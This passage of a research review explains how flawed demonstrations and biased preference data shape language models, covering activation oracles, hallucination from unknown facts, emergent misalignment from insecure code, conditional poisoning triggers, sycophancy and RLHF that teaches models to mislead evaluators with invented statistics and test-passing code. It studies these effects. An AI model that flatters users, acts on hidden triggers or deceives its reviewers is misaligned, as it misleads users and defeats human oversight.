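Oracles also sound equally confident whether or not they are guessing. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words and asked them how confident they were. The stated numbers were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. When the researchers asked each question twenty times, the right answer came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%. Bauer and colleagues used this kind of agreement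 between samples as a filter. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded four fifths of the cases.

Imitating a better-informed writer would produce this mix of confident wording and varying answers, as in the biography example. But some wrong answers have another cause. When Torrielli and colleagues gave the oracles a list of the 20 possible words and scored each one, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled for one. A list makes the task easier, but it doesn't show which word is right, so the oracles must have extracted some information that their free answers didn't express. The researchers attribute this partly to generic words such as "secret", which take probability away from the right word.

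A question about a model's internal state can prompt a made-up answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, which answer such questions, and found that the oracles also made things up confidently. They found these inventions harder to recognize than those in free descriptions, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

### The text itself as the target

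*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the source text, word for word, as the training target. The verbalizer receives the activation at the last token and is trained to reconstruct the whole text, up to 64 tokens long. A separate model then answers questions using only this reconstruction, so a reader can see what the verbalizer recovered before anyone asks a question.

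They compared it with an activation oracle and two other verbalizers, LatentQA and UAV, which were also trained on questions and answers. All of them read activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives their average scores for recovering the gist and details of ordinary texts, and their results for naming the patient in short medical summaries unlike the training texts.

| Verbalizer | Gist and details | Right name | Invented name |
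|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 9% | 90% |
| UAV | 0.492 | 8% | 87% |
| Source text as target | 0.458 | 0% | 6% |
| Source text, then preference training | 0.608 | 3% | 10% |

A verbalizer trained only on word-for-word targets beat the activation oracle but not the two stronger baselines. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary reconstruction treats every token as equally important, while training on questions and answers teaches a verbalizer what matters.

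For preference training, the researchers sampled eight reconstructions per activation and scored them by whether a model could answer questions from them and how well their names and numbers matched the source. They then trained the verbalizer to favor the better reconstructions over the worse ones. Fine-tuning it on the better ones alone hardly helped, so the contrast was essential. After four rounds of preference training, 28% of the reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from less than 1%. The verbalizer's accuracy at identifying a patient's sex also fell from 96% to 70%, no better than guessing without any input.

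The low rate of invented names is harder to explain. It was there before preference training, so that training can't be the cause. A single activation is unlikely to hold every word of a 64-token text, so source texts, like answers, probably contain information the activation lacks. If training on such targets were enough to cause invented names, this verbalizer should produce them too. A more likely reason is that the other verbalizers had to answer a direct question about the name. Zhao and colleagues' verbalizer could write a reconstruction without a name, and the separate model could then reply that it didn't know. Their comparison changed both the target and the form of the task, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

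### What an oracle learns to leave out

Loose targets can also teach a verbalizer to omit information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations.

When reading models that gave hints and had trained only on this game, oracles were worst at naming the hidden word if they had trained on a model with the same secret. They named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

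The oracles still encoded the hidden word, and a linear probe could identify it from their internal activations far more often than chance. The word became less likely as an answer mainly in the later layers. Undoing oracle training in some of the middle layers, especially 18 to 23, partly restored its likelihood.

All the oracles trained on the same kinds of questions and answers, and only the source of the activations differed. The hidden word left a trace in the activations, but the standard answers presumably never required it, so an oracle could lower its loss by treating the word as background. The restaurant descriptions that left out attributes had a similar effect, but each of the oracles' training answers may have been correct, and the gap was in the choice of questions.

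Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test this explanation by changing the questions. A simple test would be to add questions whose answer is the hidden word. The study covered only one base model and five words, and the differences between oracles were smaller when the subject models had learned to refuse to reveal the hidden word.

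## What do flawed human demonstrations teach?

Like researchers who train verbalizers, people who write demonstrations (the answers that a model imitates in supervised fine-tuning) can't see what the model's internal state contains. They may therefore write a correct answer that depends on information the model lacks, which can teach the model to guess. They may also make the same mistake every time, and a wrong demonstration can affect much more than the model's answer to that one question.

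### Correct answers the model doesn't know

Suppose a demonstrator answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". The answer is correct, but a model that never encountered this fact in pretraining can only memorize it or learn to answer such questions with a confident place name. By 2023, several researchers had suggested that such examples teach models to make up facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google language model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. To find out which facts the model could already recall, they asked it each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of these 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned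 the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts.

The more unknown facts a dataset contained, the less accurate the model became. This could be because it had fewer useful examples to learn from, so the researchers also trained it on each dataset with the unknown facts removed. If they stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had memorized every example, the unknown facts clearly reduced its accuracy. The model had learned most of the known facts early and most of the unknown ones late, much as BERT learned the topics of news stories before it memorized the wrong labels.

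A simple formula described test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. If half of the facts are unknown, memorizing them all should cost about 4.2 percentage points. The measured drop between the best stopping point and the end of training was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The effect extended to types of question that were not in the training data, although it was smaller. Learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company.

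Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category of fact at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy on all test questions and on those it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, best stopping point | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
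| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in some random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The best training data were facts that the model recalled unreliably, so demonstrators shouldn't restrict themselves to what a model already knows perfectly.

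Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned a habit of answering without relying on what it knows. The bottom row of the table is also consistent with another explanation, that memorizing new facts interfered with old ones, because a model that had only learned to guess when it didn't know the answer would still get the well-known facts right. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that fits this explanation, which is that after a model learns new facts, words from the answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. The paper also notes that earlier studies mostly mixed several types of knowledge in training and tested only questions that a model has to answer from memory, so the size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model.

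### Where the guesses come from

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what a model answers when it doesn't know. They expected it to learn a single "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions, the one with the lowest average loss on the unfamiliar training examples. With cross-entropy, this guess matches how often each target answer appears in those examples, as with the birthplaces in the biographies.

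Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, separately on two datasets of multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In the first dataset, the target answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but half of the unfamiliar questions had the target B and the other half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C, even when the right answer was A or D.

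The researchers could also train the model to admit ignorance instead of guessing blindly. On trivia questions, they replaced the target answers for unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know", and the model then gave this answer more often as the questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to randomly chosen questions, the model learned how often to give this answer, but gave it about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

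Rewards worked the same way. In one experiment, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, and declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

Developers often train small models on answers from larger ones, which know more. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested whether this causes the same problem. They had LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then made a training set from each model's answers, replacing wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller model on each set.

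When the smaller model learned from the larger model's set, it gave 125% more wrong answers on average and 11% more right ones. After five passes through the data, for example, it gave 1,134 wrong answers instead of 426 on about 17,500 test questions. It was wrong on 13% of the questions it tried to answer, instead of 6%.

This doesn't prove that the unfamiliar answers were the cause. The larger model knew more, so its training set contained fewer "I don't know" targets, as Wee and Baghdadi point out. The smaller model may just have become more likely to answer, and the extra questions it answered were probably harder. Kang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because they kept the number of "I don't know" targets constant and changed only which questions had them.

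Training a model to admit ignorance can also make it decline questions it could have answered correctly. When Gekhman and colleagues used "I don't know" as the target for every unknown fact in a dataset where half the facts were unknown, the share of all test questions the model got wrong fell from 57% to 22%, but the share it got right also fell, from 43% to 36%.

### English prompts and foreign replies

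Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. In the model's system card, a report released with it in February 2026, Anthropic gives the example of an early version replying in Russian to a despairing user who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

The model's activations pointed to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious cue. At the word "next", an activation oracle's output described the text as one that "opens with Russian", and a component of the activations associated with Russia became active. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the reply was still in Russian. They also examined five conversations that had each switched to a different language. The descriptions of the activations mentioned the language of the reply long before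 the reply began, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training data that matched this description.

If these data were the cause, the model learned what cross-entropy rewards. Each response may have been a good answer to the original prompt, in that prompt's language. Once the prompt was in English, the model could no longer see the original language directly, but a translation can keep traces of the original in its phrasing and subject matter. A model could lower its loss by using these traces to predict the language of the response. The faulty prompts could be a tiny share of all English prompts and still a large share of those that read like translations from Russian.

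The researchers observed the foreign-language replies, the early signs in the activations and the faulty data, and inferred that the data caused the replies. This is a good inference, because they predicted an unusual fault before they found it. But they don't report retraining the model without the faulty pairs, or with the responses translated too, and they don't say how many faulty pairs there were.

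Another fault in the same model looked more like memorization. For example, Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48 to a math problem while its own calculations kept giving 24. The researchers suspected that it had memorized training problems that came with wrong answers, and they report that descriptions of its activations helped them trace the behavior to those data. The mismatched translations could affect any prompt that sounded foreign, but a memorized answer gives the model no rule to apply to other problems.

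### Unsteady and biased demonstrators

Demonstrators who make inconsistent mistakes do little harm to a model that always chooses its most likely answer, because choosing this way amounts to taking a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can outperform even a single demonstrator, if that demonstrator's mistakes are uniformly random. Suppose a chess teacher has four possible moves in every position, picks one at random 80% of the time, and plays the best one the rest of the time. The best move then appears in 40% of the demonstrations and each of the others in 20%, so the model will play perfectly.

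Now suppose the teacher plays well but trades queens too early in 60% of the positions where a trade is possible. The same model will then trade queens every time, which makes it worse than the teacher in those positions.

A habit can also be rare in the data as a whole but be the most common behavior in the situations where it occurs. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. Every recipe for fish or seafood was poisonous, and no others were.

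The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to recipes. When the person was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were malicious or harmful, compared with none when the person was bored on a road trip. For questions about making money quickly, the rate was 4.3% in the maritime industry and 0% in general. Isolating the effect of the pattern would require a comparison with a model trained on the same number of poisonous recipes spread across all kinds of dishes. Even without that comparison, the experiment shows that four times as many good examples did not cancel out the bad ones, and that the fault spread from recipes to advice about boredom and money.

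### From insecure code to malicious advice

Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws and the answers didn't mention them. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did none of this.

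*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and math. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice in the same areas did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, but this may be partly because the grading system counted satirical replies as incoherent.

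A model trained on bad car advice could learn to give bad advice only about cars, or to answer every question as a malicious or reckless character would. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to represent many such characters, or personas, in pretraining. Strengthening a bad persona is an easy way to lower the loss because it makes all the wrong answers in the training data more likely. But it also changes the model's answers to everything else.

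To test this, they looked for components of GPT-4o's activations that became stronger after training on wrong answers. One normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. This is good evidence that the component helps cause the behavior, but it doesn't rule out other causes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes two competing explanations, one based on the intentions that the training data imply and the other on properties of the training process. According to the paper, researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, so nobody has properly tested them against one another.

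Language models instructed to write bad answers produced most of the bad demonstrations in these experiments, so the texts might contain traces of those instructions that human mistakes would lack. However, Wang and colleagues got similar results when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, which involves no demonstrations. They also fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data, and broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The evidence that ordinary human errors cause broad misalignment is therefore weak.

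### How many bad examples it takes

Several groups have mixed good and bad examples to find out how many bad ones it takes to cause broad misalignment. The table compares three studies of GPT-4o, including Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*

| Study | Bad examples | Good examples | Share of bad examples at which misalignment appeared on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
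| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | 75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 25% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong answers on finance, health or law | Correct answers on the same subject | 90% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong code | Correct code | None of the shares tested (10% to 90%) |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful chat answers | Under 0.4% of answers misaligned at every share up to 90% |

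The difference between 25% and 90% for health advice may be partly because Ouyang and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely answer, which can hide occasional behavior. They also contradict themselves about small amounts of bad data. In the abstract, they report that training data with 10–25% wrong answers dramatically reduced performance on the subject itself, but in the results section they call the effect insignificant.

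Bad examples can affect a model even if it rarely gives misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues repeated their questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure-code examples. With these prompts, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the training data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. The model could easily tell code from chat, so it could learn to misbehave in one context and not the other. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, by contrast, the good and bad answers were to the same kinds of request.

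Wang and colleagues found a possible early sign of such hidden effects. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the component associated with bad characters was already noticeably stronger, although the model's answers to their test questions showed no misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues describe another experiment, in which GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 individually harmless examples mixed with about 3,000 ordinary ones. The 90 examples gave personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer, and all used the same unusual answer format. When a prompt asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Without the format, it behaved normally.

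The share of bad examples is therefore as poor a guide to what a model learns as the noise rate, and bad examples also differ in their effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that removing 20% of them can lower a model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones are removed. The original model matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on a set of questions, before it had seen any bad examples, to partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers.

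Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use at most about fifty questions, some fewer than ten, and that the results change with the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. A model that has merely become less competent can also look misaligned.

They therefore built a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and excluded items from the same subject area as the training data. They applied it to eight open models, each trained on 13 datasets. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in bad behavior, so the bad answers caused the increase, rather than fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behavior often misbehaved in different ways.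 Wang and colleagues had similarly noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

### When there is an innocent reason for the fault

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users explicitly asking for it and giving a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. This model did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The researchers' explanation is that the original answers suggest malicious intent, while the same answers to a student or teacher don't.

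The answers were identical in both versions, so the comparison is strong evidence that the effect depends on more than their text. In the educational version, the answers were no longer errors, because the users wanted insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) finds that models trained on this version still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original, which suggests that they had not simply learned to follow requests. The models picked up the narrow fault without most of the broad misbehavior. Developers have since used the same idea as a remedy, adding prompts during training that explain away a fault.

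Some of the broad misbehavior remained. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 after training on the educational version, using questions presented as material for a class. On average, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without this framing. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o reacted much less to the classroom framing, with only 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

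## What do consistent errors in preference data teach?

A demonstrator's mistakes are in the text that a model imitates, while a rater's mistakes reach the model through a reward model's scores. The usual mathematical model of raters' choices predicts which of their mistakes persist.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every output a score *r* and assumes that raters prefer output A to output B with probability

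P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Developers fit the scores by minimizing cross-entropy on the raters' choices. With enough data, the gap between two outputs' learned scores approaches the log-odds of those choices, ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that raters choose the first output over the second.

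Suppose raters hit the wrong button in a random share *ρ* of comparisons. By the same formula as for flipped labels, the better output then wins with probability (1 − 2*ρ*)P + *ρ* instead of P. This stays above one half as long as *ρ* is below one half. If the true gap is 2 and *ρ* is 20%, the better output wins 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the learned gap shrinks to about 1, but the order stays the same. With more than two outputs, no set of scores fits the flipped data exactly. But if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores still rank outputs by how often they win, and random flips don't change that ranking.

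Now suppose raters favor some feature *f*, such as length, in addition to quality *u*. If *b* is the strength of this bias, they choose A with probability

σ(*u*(A) − *u*(B) + *b*[*f*(A) − *f*(B)]),

and the reward model learns the score *u* + *bf*. The bias is now part of what the model will later try to maximize.

The choices depend only on differences between scores, so they determine the scores only up to a constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training.) A bias that is equal for all outputs therefore cancels. A rater who overvalues every answer by three points makes the same choices as one who judges every answer correctly.

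In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer is correct and 100 words long, while the other is 400 words long and gets a detail wrong. Raters unknowingly add half a point for every 100 words.

| | Short, correct answer | Long, flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 1 |
| Bonus for length | 0.5 | 2 |
| Score the reward model learns | 2.5 | 3 |

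The bias raises the share of comparisons in which raters pick the long answer from 27% to 62%, so it changes 35 of every 100 choices. If raters had instead flipped 35% of their choices at random, the long answer would win only 43% of comparisons, and the short one would still get the higher score.

The bias has a larger effect when raters are poor judges of quality. If they had no medical training and noticed only a fifth of the difference in quality, they would choose the long answer 79% of the time.

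### Shifted and scrambled ratings

Raters often record which of two answers they prefer and how much better it is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the ratings run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), and the reward model learns both the scores and how large a gap between scores corresponds to each rating. To test how errors affect the model, the researchers corrupted a dataset of human ratings in two ways. In one version, they moved ratings one step up or down, and in the other, they replaced ratings with random ones. The table shows how often the resulting reward models gave the better answer a higher score on a standard benchmark, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

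| Share of ratings corrupted | Moved by one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every rating by one step did no measurable harm, while replacing every rating at random left almost nothing to learn. Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-step errors "systematic", but each affected rating was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors didn't favor any kind of answer, and the result doesn't show that systematic errors are harmless. The errors also never reversed a preference. A rating of +1 became +2 or 0, which is a tie.

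A random replacement reverses a clear preference three times out of seven. When half of the ratings are replaced, about 21% of clear preferences point the wrong way and 71% still point the right way, so the reward model can learn the right order with more data. When all are replaced, both directions are equally common.

Some truly consistent errors would also do little damage. If every rater exaggerated how much better the preferred answer was, the reward model could learn that a given rating corresponds to a smaller gap. But if every rating moved one step toward the longer answer, ties would become preferences for the longer answer, slight preferences for shorter answers would become ties, and the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test such a shift.

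Errors that follow a recognizable pattern are not always worse than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons of their movements, and made some comparisons more likely to be wrong depending on features of those movements. Some patterned errors badly hurt a method designed to filter out random ones. But when the errors fell mainly on pairs of movements that used very different amounts of force, a walking robot trained with the same method learned better than it did with uniformly random errors at the same rate.

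### Length, agreement and confident tone

Researchers have known for several years that human preferences contain biases that reward models can learn. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model based on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the language model learned to write longer answers of lower quality. According to Shapira and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

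There is less evidence about confident tone. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues as showing that people tend to approve flawed answers that sound assertive. A reward model trained on such approvals could learn to favor confidence, but this finding doesn't measure how much confidence the training adds.

A reward model can also be more biased than the people it learned from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. They then asked people and preference models, including four reward models and three commercial chatbots, to choose between versions with and without the exaggeration.

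Overall, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of comparisons. They preferred the wordier answer about 60% of the time and the one with list formatting 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, so reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those cases, but disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Reward models were much like people in how often they favored the answer that agreed more with the user, while chatbots chose that answer in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

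The researchers then examined 2,500 comparisons from the dataset that all four reward models had trained on. When only one of two answers used list formatting, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. These biases are mild, but ranking can turn a mild bias into a near-certain preference. If lists add even a little to the score, a reward model will always rank an answer with a list above an otherwise equal answer without one. The same thing happened with the birthplaces in the biography example.

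This doesn't explain all of the gap. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, whereas reward models scored them favorably. The training comparisons came from ordinary answers, where some jargon may accompany expertise. A reward model may have learned to reward jargon without learning to penalize too much of it. So the training data are a plausible source of the bias, but the raters' preferences may have been more sensible than the scoring the model learned from them.

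### From a biased score to biased behavior

When developers train a language model toward high scores, they usually penalize it for drifting far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each output *y* by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(*βr*(*y*)),

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes.

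Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score exactly one point higher than corrections, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement in 73% of comparisons. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^*β*, where a larger *β* means stronger training. The model then agrees 54% of the time at *β* = 1, 76% at *β* = 2 and 96% at *β* = 4. Strong training can therefore make the model agree almost always, even though raters preferred agreement only about three times in four.

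Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(*βr*) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections. Because the exponential gives the highest scores much more weight, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement more common under strong training, even if corrections score better on average. A model that almost never agrees with false claims to begin with changes little unless the gap in scores is very large.

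They also work out which choices by raters produce such a gap. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, can't produce it on their own. Provided the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average log-odds in mixed comparisons, which pair an agreeing answer with a correction, determine whether agreement gets a higher average score. The side that wins more often can still get the lower average score. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of mixed pair but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the claim is dangerous, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its average log-odds are slightly negative, so corrections get the higher average score.

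Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user who is wrong. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

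They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on questions where the reward model favored it and reduced agreement on the others. This supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the change. But the researchers didn't collect new preferences or vary the raters' bias, so the experiment shows how a biased score changes behavior but not where the bias came from.

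One possible source of sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person is likely to believe any mistake the question contains. They haven't tested this.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. This fits the theory well, but a company's explanation of one failed update is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

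### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Biases toward length or flattery are at least easy to notice. Wen and colleagues studied what happens when people can't easily tell right outputs from wrong ones. In their main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. They trained it with a reward model based either on human judgments of such arguments or on general chatbot preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Thirty-five evaluators with experience in reading and question answering then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

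In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model, but they had noticed that evaluators tended to try a few simple test cases. They imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own tests.

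| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all, so most of the extra approval was unearned. Evaluators didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after the models were trained than before.

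The trained question-answering model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were self-contradictory less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed all the tests evaluators came up with, though training had not used those tests. In one case, a program passed all the evaluators' tests but failed about three quarters of the full test suite.

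Wen and colleagues also trained models with correct rewards. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward, not preference training itself, caused the problem. However, the experiments used small models and strict time limits, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why training would have this effect in general in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They are concerned with a plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. If human reviewers decide which research is good, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the rest.

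Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain. The model now makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 18% of them instead of 50%. The number they catch falls from 100 to 18, while the number they miss falls only from 100 to 82, so reviewers who judge the model by the errors they catch would overestimate how much it improved.

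Training in this example still improves the model. It becomes harmful if a subtle error also makes an output look better, as an invented statistic does, because the reward then makes that error more common. Trying many outputs and keeping the ones raters like is enough to find such errors, even without any aim to deceive.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be especially serious in safety research, because nobody can safely find out whether an advanced system is dangerous by releasing it and waiting for mistakes. They also expect AI systems to make different errors from human researchers, so reviewers may not know what to look for. They acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch, and they don't measure how quickly that will change.

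Reviewers may not be able to keep up by questioning the model or looking things up. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed those data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to give the right answer. The researchers suggest that much of the improvement may have come from people answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it gives them no way to catch the model's mistakes on other questions.

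They also ran two new experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. Participants knew that the model, a version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. In one experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. In the other experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers helped participants when the model was wrong but didn't make them more accurate overall.

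In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to these simple methods and provide little evidence about more elaborate ways of helping reviewers. They didn't train a model on the participants' judgments. If developers did, equal trust in everything a model writes would cancel out when reviewers compared two of its answers, like the generous rater's three points. But reviewers who trust the model because they can't check it have little besides style to help them choose between those answers.

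### When a program gives the reward

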